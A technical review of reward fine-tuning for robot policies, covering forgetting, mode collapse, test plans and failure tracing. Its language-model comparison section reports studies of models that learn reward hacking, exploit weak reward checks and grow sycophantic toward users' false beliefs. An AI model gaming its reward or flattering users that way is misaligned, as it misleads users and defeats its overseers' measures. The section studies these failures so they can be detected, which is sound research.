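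On this evidence, reward fine-tuning on one task is most likely to make a policy worse at other tasks when the training has only one object and one instruction, when it copies stored successes, or when large updates reach all the weights. Korniak and colleagues tested the effect of updating all the weights while copying successes on 64 tasks. Training the whole model lowered success on unseen objects by 10.6 points, compared with 2.2 points when they trained only the part that generates actions. But the fully trained model also scored more than 12 points higher on the trained tasks than the partly trained one.

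All of these results on reward fine-tuning come from simulation. Yadav and colleagues and Garg and colleagues measured forgetting on real robots, but after supervised training. Real robots can't easily repeat the training that worked in simulation. At the pace of the T-shirt-folding robot described earlier, 16 attempts in 70 minutes, the 10,240 attempts that Hu and colleagues used for each LIBERO Spatial task would take about a month of nonstop operation. A team with a real robot will probably use far fewer attempts, reuse old data and mix in demonstrations, which removes some of the conditions that seem to have prevented forgetting.

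### A test plan

For the robot that puts a carrot on a plate, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the held-out tasks before training. Include close relatives, such as putting a potato on the plate, and tasks with other motions, such as closing the drawer or pushing a cup. Leave out tasks that the initial policy never even attempts correctly, since they can't reveal forgetting.
2. Run the initial policy on all of them. If a task made the list because the policy did well on it in a short trial, collect new results for the comparison. Some of that early success was luck, and its disappearance would look like forgetting.
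3. Swap the instructions. Put the carrot and the cucumber on the table and run each starting layout twice, once for each vegetable. Count the layouts in which the robot approaches the right one both times. A policy that always picks the carrot is right in half of the attempts but in none of the layouts.
4. Swap the verb too. Ask the robot to push the carrot and see whether it picks it up instead. In a test by Garg and colleagues, a policy trained on demonstrations of picking and placing made this mistake in 43% of attempts.
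5. Change the scene one factor at a time: the positions, the lighting, the camera, then the object's place partway through an attempt.
6. Repeat a smaller version of the tests at several points during training. If the losses grow while success on the carrot task has levelled off, an earlier version of the policy may be the better one to keep.
7. Report each task separately, and record the approach, the motion and the result of every attempt.

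The number of trials determines how small a drop in success rate the team can detect. With 20 trials per policy on a task, a drop from 90% to 50% will usually be statistically clear. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% just as reliably takes about 200 trials per policy. A team can rarely run that many on a real robot for every task, so it makes sense to run most of the trials on the few tasks where a loss would matter most.

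## Measuring whether varied behaviour survives

A fine-tuned policy may still manage every task it could do before, but have only one way left to do each. This mode collapse becomes a problem when something blocks the robot's usual route, as with the bottle beside the mug, or when its first grasp keeps failing and it has no other grasp to try.

Losing a mode is often harmless. A robot may never need a second route in a work cell whose layout never changes. If the lost method used to spill drinks, the policy has improved. A policy with only one response to each scene can still vary between scenes, going left in one and right in another.

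*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) fine-tuned π0 on pick-and-place tasks in 100 simulated scenes. One version drew its actions from a single bell curve, which limited it to one mode per observation. It succeeded 79.8% of the time, compared with 77.2% and 77.3% for two versions that could have several modes. Each figure comes from one training run, so the three are effectively equal. On a real arm, the single-mode policy succeeded in 75% of 120 trials, up from 21.7% for the initial policy. The paper suggests that a policy needs several modes mainly during imitation, because demonstrations may show different methods. None of its tests deliberately blocked the robot's preferred path.

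### Coverage, per-mode success and entropy

To measure variety, a team first lists the modes and writes a rule that assigns each execution to one of them, such as which side of the mug the gripper passes. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, then use three measures:

- Per-mode success is the success rate of the executions that use a given mode, or zero if none do. The average over modes gives a rare mode as much weight as a common one.
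- Mode coverage is the number of modes with a success rate of at least 80%.
- Entropy measures how evenly the executions are spread over the modes.

With pₖ as the share of executions that use mode k, and K as the number of modes, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ / log K

It is 1 for an even split and 0 when every execution uses the same mode. Here are three possible policies for the carrot task:

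| Policy | Left / right | Overall success | Average per-mode success | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50 / 50 | 60% | 60% | 0 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Uneven | 95 / 5 | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 | 0.29 |
| Collapsed | 100 / 0 | 100% | 50% | 1 of 2 | 0.00 |

The last policy always succeeds but has lost one of its two routes. Its coverage is still higher than the initial policy's, because the initial policy completes neither route reliably. Entropy doesn't measure success, so a policy that fails equally often on both sides scores 1. A team therefore needs both measures. It also has to repeat the same starting layout many times, or a policy that always goes left in one scene and right in another will look varied.

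### How a correct reward removes a route

Suppose both routes always succeed, but the left one takes 10 steps and the right one 12. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the left route is worth 0.904 and the right one 0.886. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's ratio between two executions A and B is

π∗(A) / π∗(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

The rewards differ by 0.018. With β at 0.01, exp(0.018/β) is about 6, so an initial 50/50 split becomes about 86/14. With β at 0.1, the split is 54/46, and with β at 0.001 the longer route practically disappears.

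A small difference in reliability has the same effect. If chance decides whether an attempt succeeds, and the routes succeed 96% and 94% of the time, a β of 0.01 turns an even split between them into 88/12.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem engineers set, so better exploration or longer training won't prevent it. A route that starts rare also stays rare if it has the same reward as the common one, whatever the value of β.

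They propose giving rarer successes a slightly higher reward. If the initial policy goes left 90% of the time and both routes earn the same reward, adding β · log 9 (0.022 when β is 0.01) to the reward for going right makes the best policy take both routes equally often. This requires computing the probability of each execution under the initial policy, which is hard for a diffusion policy. They tested the method on language models and on models that design molecules.

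Many teams train robots without a KL penalty. For that case, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one route can crowd out another even when both earn the same. They analyse a simplified learner that chooses directly among outcomes and adjusts its choice to raise the average reward. The ratio between two outcomes then changes at the rate

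d/dt log(p₁ / p₂) = p₁ · a₁ − p₂ · a₂

where p is an outcome's current share and a its advantage. Suppose 60% of executions succeed on the left, 30% succeed on the right and 10% fail. The average reward is 0.9, so every success has an advantage of 0.1. The rate is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, which is positive, so the left route gains on the right one simply because it is already more common.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call collapse inevitable. In this example, the drift rate equals the failure rate times the gap between the two shares, so drift slows as failures become rarer. If every outcome receives the same reward, all advantages are zero and there is no drift. The argument is strongest for a policy that still fails often and trains without a KL penalty.

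Another test used a grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training but ended up going almost only to the one with 35 paths, even with a bonus for random behaviour.

To prevent this, they divide each reward by the fraction of attempts in the group that had the same outcome. If all eight attempts succeed, six on the left and two on the right, the rewards become 1.33 and 4. GRPO's advantages are then about −0.58 for the left and +1.73 for the right, so training shifts the policy towards the right until the two balance.

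With this correction, training pushes the policy to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward, which is risky when the reward is learned. Robometer scored wrong-object failures on the drawer task almost as highly as successes, so the policy would be trained to open the wrong drawer nearly as often as the right one. The correction also doesn't work directly with algorithms that use a critic, such as PPO, and Sinha and colleagues did not test it on robots.

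### Twenty routes reduced to a few

Longhini and colleagues measured collapse in diffusion policies for simulated robots. In the Reach task, an arm has to touch a sphere and can pass an obstacle on either side. In Lift, it has to stand a peg upright and can grip it from either of two sides. In Avoid, it has to get past a group of obstacles to a finish line and can take any of 24 routes. The initial policy for each task learned from 1,000 demonstrations by a motion planner.

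The team then fine-tuned each policy with four standard methods. One adds small corrections to the actions of a frozen policy, and another steers a frozen policy by choosing the noise it starts from. The other two are versions of DPPO, the method of Ren and colleagues that trains the denoising steps themselves. Each cell gives the success rate and mode coverage, averaged over three training runs with 1,024 test executions each:

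| Policy | Reach | Lift | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 32%, 0 of 2 | 14%, 0 of 2 | 94%, 20 of 24 |
| Action corrections | 100%, 2 | 100%, 1 | 98%, 1 |
| Noise steering | 98%, 2 | 78%, 0.7 | 100%, 2 |
| DPPO, 2 steps | 93%, 2 | 99%, 1 | 100%, 6.3 |
| DPPO, last 10 steps | 99%, 2 | 100%, 1 | 100%, 1 |

On Avoid, the success rate improves only slightly, although most of the routes disappear. Longhini and colleagues suspect that they disappear because they differ in length, which would favour the shorter ones, as in the example of 10 and 12 steps.

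On Reach, both modes survived in every run, though the first version of DPPO used the two sides unevenly in some runs, with an average entropy of 0.66. The two sides are about equally good on this task, and the arm commits to one early. Since the same four methods had such different results on Reach and Avoid, a team can't predict collapse from the algorithm alone.

### A bonus for recognizable routes

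Behavioral Mode Discovery, the method that Longhini and colleagues propose, adds a bonus for variety without needing a list of the modes. It works as follows:

1. At the start of an attempt, the algorithm draws a code at random, say a number from 1 to 4, and keeps it until the attempt ends.
2. A small steering network takes the code and the robot's current state and chooses the noise from which the diffusion policy generates its actions.
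3. A classifier predicts the code from the states the robot reaches.
4. The steering network earns a bonus of log q − log p at each step, where q is the probability the classifier gives to the true code and p is the probability of drawing that code.

With four equally likely codes, the probability p of each is 0.25. If each code leads to its own route and the classifier identifies the code with certainty, the bonus is log 4, about 1.39. If all the codes lead to the same route, the classifier does no better than chance and the bonus is zero. The average bonus is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and state, which measures how much the state reveals about the code.

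The steering network first trains on the bonus alone, so that the codes become attached to different routes. The team then adds the task reward. The bonus also works with methods that change the policy itself. It had this effect on mode coverage:

| Method | Lift, without → with bonus | Avoid, without → with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Action corrections | 1 → 2 of 2 | 1 → 7.3 of 24 |
| Noise steering | 0.7 → 1.7 of 2 | 2 → 10 of 24 |
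| DPPO, 2 steps | 1 → 1 of 2 | 6.3 → 9.7 of 24 |

Success stayed at 94% or higher, except for noise steering on Lift, where it rose from 78% to 88%. But on Avoid, even the best version kept only half of the 20 routes the initial policy had mastered, and on Lift, DPPO still lost one of the two grips. In a simulated kitchen where the robot could do three of four chores in any order, some runs lost an order that began with the microwave and the burner.

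One cause is that the classifier can distinguish two codes by tiny differences in the robot's state, so the bonus is high even though the robot follows essentially the same route under both. In one of three runs where a simulated four-legged robot could walk to any of four goals, two codes led it to the same goal. Using more codes than modes can help, but the team found that too many codes, or too large a bonus, can lower success.

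On the walking task, noise steering kept only one goal, and adding an entropy or novelty bonus did not increase that number. Adding the mutual-information bonus instead raised it to 3.7 on average. Action corrections also kept 3.7 without any bonus, although they had collapsed on Lift and Avoid.

Variety does not automatically make a robot more robust. With one joint in the walking robot's leg locked, the collapsed policy succeeded 98% of the time and the varied one 69%. The varied policy's success rates for the four goals were 2%, 79%, 92% and 98%, and it kept trying all four about equally. To benefit from its variety, the robot would need to detect which modes still work and choose among them. The codes make choosing easy, because an engineer can always use the code that leads to the best goal.

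### Collapse during imitation

A policy may have lost its variety before reward fine-tuning begins. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained diffusion policies to push a T-shaped block that started 180° from its target, so the robot could turn it clockwise or counterclockwise. The team included the mirror image of every demonstration in each training batch to balance the two directions exactly.

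The policies still collapsed almost entirely to one direction. Over ten training runs, they turned the block in their more common direction in an average of 97.6% of executions, and eight of the ten never turned it the other way in 50 attempts. The more common direction differed between runs, so the task itself did not favour either. Chi and colleagues had seen a diffusion policy use two routes in their own block-pushing test, which shows that such a policy can keep both but not that it always will.

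The same thing happened on six more tasks. On two real tasks, a humanoid robot could use either arm, and the demonstrations were evenly split between them, but the trained policy used only one arm in each task. On two simulated tasks with four modes, one mode never appeared.

Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to how training adds noise. Training pairs each demonstrated action chunk with a random noise sample, so a noisy clockwise chunk can look much like a noisy counterclockwise one. The network learns to output something close to their average, and a slight bias then sends almost every execution in the same direction. The ideal denoising step, which the team calculated directly from the demonstrations, produced both directions about equally, so the collapse comes from what the network learns rather than from diffusion itself.

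The fix matches each chunk with a nearby noise sample from the same batch, so different modes start from different regions of the noise. This raised the share of the rarer direction from 2.4% to 35% without making the robot worse at pushing the block. On the QR code rotation task, the fix recovered the missing mode, but the robot succeeded in only 40% of the attempts that used that mode, and overall success fell from 86.7% to 73.3%. On the humanoid, success fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other, but with so few trials those drops could be due to chance.

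A team that measures variety only after reward fine-tuning could blame the reward for a collapse that happened earlier. It should therefore run the initial policy many times from the same starting layout before fine-tuning. If a mode doesn't appear in 50 attempts, it could still account for up to 6% of the policy's behaviour from that layout, at 95% confidence, and reward fine-tuning might make it common again.

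The tasks may also require little varied behaviour. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that standard simulated benchmarks rarely call for several different actions in the same situation, and that policies with a single fixed output for each situation do about as well on them as policies that can vary their actions. A good benchmark score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that varied behaviour has survived.

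### More successes or more kinds of success

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, found a more encouraging pattern when they fine-tuned two VLAs, π0 and π0.5, with PPO on simulated tasks. Among executions from the same starting layout, the successful ones became less alike during training, even though the executions as a whole became more alike. The success rate rose from 41% to 75% for π0 and from 52% to 77% for π0.5.

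They also measured pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts from a given start succeeds. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time from each of two starts, and another always succeeds from the first and never from the second. Both average a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts from each start, the first policy reaches 99.6%, while the second stays at 50% because it has no behaviour that works from the second start.

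*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that reward training of language models often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@K for larger K. On the robot tasks, the reward-fine-tuned π0 had a much higher pass@K than the supervised policy when K was small, but the gap narrowed as K grew.

Pass@K doesn't distinguish one successful method from several, so Li and colleagues also measured coverage@K. They collected every success from 256 attempts by the supervised policy. For each success, they found the most similar success among K new attempts, then averaged the similarities. Unlike mode coverage, this doesn't require anyone to name the modes.

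With four attempts, the reward-fine-tuned policy had a coverage of 73.1%, which the supervised policy needed eight attempts to match. From 32 attempts upwards, the supervised policy had the higher coverage. These comparisons separate variety from how often each policy succeeds:

| Measure | Supervised | Reward fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed for 64 successes | 258 | 123 |
| Coverage with 64 successes each | 95.2% | 90.9% |
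| Effective number of different successes among the 64 | 3.13 | 3.36 |

The fine-tuned policy's advantage with few attempts therefore came largely from succeeding more often. With equal numbers of successes, the supervised policy covered more of the reference set, but that set consisted of its own behaviour, which favours it. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Reward fine-tuning probably did little damage to the variety of successes here, but it is unclear whether it increased that variety.

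This result doesn't contradict the collapse on Avoid. Li and colleagues used large pretrained policies and different tasks, and they compared features that the VLA computes from its camera images. Such a score can reflect many small differences in movement without showing that the policy has lost a particular route. No one has applied both kinds of measure to the same policies.

### Whether variety helps when conditions change

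Li and colleagues then rewarded variety directly, with a method called DRIVE. It runs several attempts from the same start and measures how much each one differs from the rest. The most unusual success gets the full bonus, while the least unusual success and all failures get none. The comparison allows for differences in timing, so a robot can't earn the bonus just by moving more slowly.

With a bonus weight of 0.1, the most unusual success receives a reward of up to 1.1 instead of 1. Li and colleagues offer a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the standard result it relies on requires the added term to be zero when an attempt ends, and DRIVE's bonus is not zero then. An unusual route that succeeds 95% of the time could average 1.045, more than a common route that always succeeds, so the weight has to stay small.

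The bonus modestly improved success under changed conditions, such as new positions, objects or lighting:

| Training | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 29.2% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary reward fine-tuning | 48.1% | 71.1% |
| DRIVE | 53.4% | 73.1% |

On π0.5, letting unlikely actions gain probability faster reached 72.6%, so DRIVE's lead over simpler methods is small. Two control experiments suggest that DRIVE's gain comes from variety, since neither giving every success the same bonus nor shuffling the bonuses among the successes matched it. Successful executions also took about as long as before, which suggests that the extra variety was not just detours.

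The team had a real two-armed robot press a bell and a stapler with distracting objects nearby, on a different tabletop or under different lighting. DRIVE succeeded in 75% of 300 trials and ordinary reward fine-tuning in 64%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials, but the comparison appears to use only one trained policy per method, so chance in training could explain part of it.

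These changes affected what the robot saw but did not deliberately block its usual path. The policy may have done better because varied practice made it less sensitive to appearances, without switching to another method. A team that wants variety as protection against a blocked path should test for that directly. On the carrot task, the team can find the side that the fine-tuned policy prefers, put a bottle there, and compare that policy's success with the initial policy's. Moving the bottle into the robot's path during an attempt is a harder test, because the robot then has to give up a route it has already started.

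## Tracing a failure to its cause and comparing it with language models

When a test reveals a fault, the team has to find its cause, because different causes need different repairs. A robot may press too hard because the reward leaves out force, because the simulated surfaces are too soft, or because the initial policy already pressed that hard.

### Four comparisons

| Comparison | If the fault stays the same | If it shrinks or disappears |
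|---|---|---|
| Run the initial policy from the same starts | The fine-tuned policy inherited it | Fine-tuning caused it or made it more common |
| Retrain on a ground-truth reward | It doesn't depend on the learned reward's errors | Those errors caused it |
| Keep the reward and change the optimizer, the KL penalty or the trained weights | The training method is probably not the cause | The training method contributes |
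| Run the same policies under other physics or on hardware | It doesn't depend on the simulator's details | The simulated physics contributes |

A ground-truth reward is a control only for what it measures. A simulator reward for the carrot's position does not measure force, and neither does a learned reward, so a team investigating force also needs a run with a force term added to its reward.

Training methods are best compared at equal success or equal reward. After the same number of steps, a slower method can look safer only because it has changed the policy less. Luo and colleagues did 20 runs of their noise selector, covering every combination of two tasks, two learned rewards and two optimizers (PPO and GRPO). Wrong-object failures rose in 11 runs, including some with each optimizer, so the choice between PPO and GRPO doesn't explain the increase.

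Each version also needs several training runs, because runs can differ by chance. A fault can have two causes at once, and removing either one alone may make it disappear.

### One failure, four comparisons

Suppose the carrot robot now slams the carrot onto the plate. These invented figures show the share of attempts that succeed and the share in which the impact exceeds 30 N:

| Policy | Success | Above 30 N |
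|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 60% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on the learned reward with GRPO | 95% | 40% |
| Retrained on the simulator's position reward | 96% | 38% |
| Retrained on position and force | 94% | 9% |
| Learned reward, PPO instead of GRPO | 95% | 41% |
| Learned reward, with a KL penalty | 80% | 25% |
| Earlier checkpoint of the GRPO run | 80% | 26% |
| Initial policy on a real arm | 55% | 22% |
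| GRPO policy on a real arm | 90% | 75% |

The initial policy slams the carrot less often than the fine-tuned policy, but it also delivers fewer carrots. If all the hard impacts happen during successful deliveries, the share of deliveries with a hard impact rises from about 17% to 42%, so fine-tuning made the robot rougher.

Retraining on the carrot's true position changes almost nothing, which rules out mistakes in the learned reward as the main cause. Adding force to the reward removes the increase, so the main cause is that the original reward left out force.

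PPO gives the same result as GRPO. The KL penalty seems to help, but no more than stopping training early would, since an earlier checkpoint with the same success rate is just as gentle.

On the real arm, both policies exceed the limit more often, possibly because the simulated plate is too soft. By the spring formula, a plate four times as stiff doubles the impact force. The team can check this explanation by stiffening the simulated plate and rerunning both policies. If the simulated forces then match the real ones, the team needs to change the simulated plate as well as the reward. Otherwise, a force penalty tuned in simulation will be too weak.

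### How true reward rises and falls in language models

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers it preferred, then fine-tuned a language model on the smaller models' scores, using PPO without a KL penalty. The true reward first rose and then fell, following

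R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is about 1.8, at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20. The true reward falls back to its starting value when d reaches 12.2.

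Larger reward models did better because their β was smaller, while the constant α hardly depended on the size of the reward model. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores still raises the true reward, but by less than it raises the scores. Such a fall therefore needs another cause, such as noise with larger extremes or an error that gives a particular kind of bad answer too high a score.

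*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains the early rise and accounts for the effect of data. If the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a model at KL divergence K can gain at most σ·√(2K) on average. The number of human comparisons, M, sets a second limit that grows roughly as √log M. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The paper's experiments fit this slow growth well, but they only selected or reweighted existing answers and did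 not use reinforcement learning.

To demonstrate the same mechanism in a robot, a team would measure true success at many checkpoints. True success should peak and then fall while the learned reward keeps rising. A more accurate reward model should delay the fall, and training on a ground-truth reward should prevent it. The formula may not carry over, since a success rate can't exceed 100%. If success keeps rising in the simulator and falls only on the real arm, the likelier cause is a difference between simulated and real physics.

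KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing optimizers. Gao and colleagues found that, for a similar gain, PPO moved much further from the initial model than best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Plotting true success against the learned reward gives a fairer comparison.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that optimization makes sycophancy more common when answers that agree with the false belief receive more reward than answers that correct it. The paper uses the same reweighting formula that predicts wrong-object failures.

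For each question, public reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. With best-of-N selection, a larger N made the model agree with the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the others. The evidence from reinforcement learning is limited to one PPO-trained model, which was more sycophantic than the model it started from.

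The size of the change also depends on p, the share of agreeing answers before training. Other things being equal, it is proportional to p·(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time and about 0.02 when it agrees 2% of the time. A model that rarely agrees before training therefore changes little.

A robot's wrong-object failures have the same mechanism as the language-model failures only if the reward scores of the initial policy's executions predict whether training makes those failures more common or rarer. An increase alone would show only a similar symptom. Even with the same mechanism, the reward's error can have a different origin. Shapira and colleagues trace the error in language models to people who prefer agreeable answers, whereas a robot's reward model may fail to tell two drawers apart.

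They also derive the smallest penalty that stops the increase. In the notation used for the drawer task, it is

β · log(M₁ / M₀)

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial policy's faulty executions and M₀ the average over the rest. With the simplified drawer scores and 1/β at 1, the penalty is about 0.32, which would keep wrong-object failures at 14.1%. Using it requires a reliable detector for the fault, and Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

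### Long answers and other unpriced costs

Language models trained on preferences often become wordy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes length as a surface feature that tends to go with high scores and is easier to produce than better reasoning. The reward doesn't account for the reader's time. The paper describes a similar gap when a reward checks only the final answer, because a lucky guess with invented reasoning then receives the same reward as a sound derivation.

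A reward can fail to penalize a fault or can reward it. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't penalize shaking, whereas a reward model that scores long answers higher rewards length. To find out which case applies to a robot, a team can compare the scores of smooth and shaky successes from the initial policy. If the scores are equal, the shaking has another cause, such as noisy exploration, and reducing that noise should help. If the shaky successes score higher, training pushes the policy towards shaking, as it pushes language models towards longer answers.

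Penalizing one unwanted behavior may not fix the wider problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization and might have made it worse. Similarly, a robot trained with a jerk penalty could still press too hard.

### When the reward has to check an image

Models that answer questions about images are a closer comparison, because their reward depends on what a picture shows. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained such models to decide whether to answer a question about an image or refuse it as unsafe. A much larger model then judged which responses exploited the reward:

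| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Output format, with a strong preference for refusing | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Keywords from a reference answer added | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Keyword check for visual evidence also added | 27.7% | 14.1% |

The check for visual evidence slightly worsened results at every model size, probably because a model could pass it by naming objects without using the image properly. On questions about charts, a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, and this lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that an unreliable check can do more harm than no check. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different tasks, so they don't isolate the checker's effect.

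To separate new failures from old ones, Yao and colleagues looked only at responses that scored higher than the starting model's response to the same question. In several settings, exploitation was more common among these than among all responses, so the gains in reward were concentrated on bad responses. This doesn't prove, as they claim, that training created the failures, because the starting model may have failed on the same questions. A robot team can check for this by also labelling the initial policy's execution from each starting state.

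A robot version of the experiment needs a second camera that the original reward model doesn't use. The mechanism is the same as in language models if training increases the share of attempts that look successful only from the reward model's camera, and if retraining with a reward that uses both views removes the increase. A few misjudged images aren't enough to show this, because the initial policy can produce them too.

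### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on three language tasks and one simulated robot task, in which OpenVLA had to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings. Among models with similar success on the new task, those trained with GRPO kept nearly all of their old abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost many.

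Their explanation is that many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the policy it started from. They tested this on a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any even digit for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one. Suppose that, for one image of an even digit, the network outputs 4 in 50% of cases, 8 in 30% and 7 in 20%. Reinforcement learning can remove the 7s and keep the 4s and 8s in the same proportion. Training on demonstrations that always answer 0 would pull the network towards an answer it never gave.

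The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small network and 71% in the language models. Supervised training on the correct answers closest to the network's original behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distance from the original behaviour matters more than the algorithm.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small study, two models drifted equally far by a measure other than KL divergence, yet one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on the KL divergence on the old task, which the usual penalty doesn't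 measure.

The learning rate may affect forgetting more than whether the training text came from the model itself. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found this in models trained to copy another model. Even correct demonstrations can do harm. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that copying a demonstrator's style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers.

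To test whether KL divergence also explains forgetting in robot policies, a study would have to do more than show that reinforcement learning forgets less. It would have to bring supervised and reward-trained policies to the same success rate, try several learning rates for each, and measure KL divergence on old and new tasks. If forgetting follows the divergence regardless of the training method, the explanation carries over. The run without LoRA by Hu and colleagues can't settle this, because it used only one learning rate.

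### Losing variety with a correct reward

A language model's outputs can lose their variety even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, according to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which distinguishes this collapse from reward errors. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a stronger result for a simplified learner that chooses among several equally good answers. When trained using GRPO with no KL penalty and small enough steps, the learner eventually gives only one of them. As in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, an answer that gets ahead by chance then extends its lead. The proof concerns the limit of endless training, so it doesn't show how much variety a normal run loses.

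*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that output variety kept declining without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training tasks. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which preference training greatly reduced variety despite a KL penalty.

Image generators resemble diffusion policies most closely, because both remove noise step by step. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that training in this setting estimates the KL penalty from the model's current outputs, so once the model stops producing a certain kind of image, no samples of that kind remain to correct it. The paper's method adds a reward for differences within each group of images, among other changes. At the same level of reward, it produced 4% to 81% more variety than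 competing methods.

For a robot, the test starts with two routes that the initial policy uses and that have exactly the same reward, duration and reliability. The team trains several policies on a ground-truth reward. If each run loses one route but the lost route varies between runs, training is probably amplifying chance leads, as in the proof. If every run loses the same route, the other probably has some hidden advantage.

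### What text doesn't have

The result of a robot's action depends on friction, stiffness and the exact point of contact, so the same command can lift one carrot and crush another. Text has no direct counterpart to contact, because a token meets no physical resistance.

Because a moving robot arm has momentum, its earlier actions constrain its later ones. A language model can stop after any token, but an arm needs room to brake, so it may still hit a glass after the policy detects a mistake.

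Motors also have limits, so the executed motion can differ from the command. If a joint can turn at no more than 2 radians per second, commands of 3 and 10 produce the same motion and earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't correct commands that drift further above the limit, as with a force cap in the controller. KL divergence measured on the commands would register this drift even though the motion hasn't changed.

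Gears loosen and gripper pads wear smooth, so an unchanged policy that passed its test in January may drop objects in June. To distinguish wear from a fault in the policy, a team can save simple reference motions and repeat them at regular intervals.

A person can discard a language model's bad answer, and best-of-N selection does so routinely, but a robot can't undo breaking a glass. It can compare candidate actions only before carrying them out, using a critic or a world model that may be wrong. Software agents can also cause lasting harm, for example by deleting files, but a backup can often restore them.

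To test whether one of these physical factors causes a fault, a team can replay the recorded commands while changing only the mass, friction, stiffness or motor limits. If the fault appears at some values and not at others, it depends on the physics. The policy may still be part of the cause, because a more robust one might have produced commands that work across the whole range of values.
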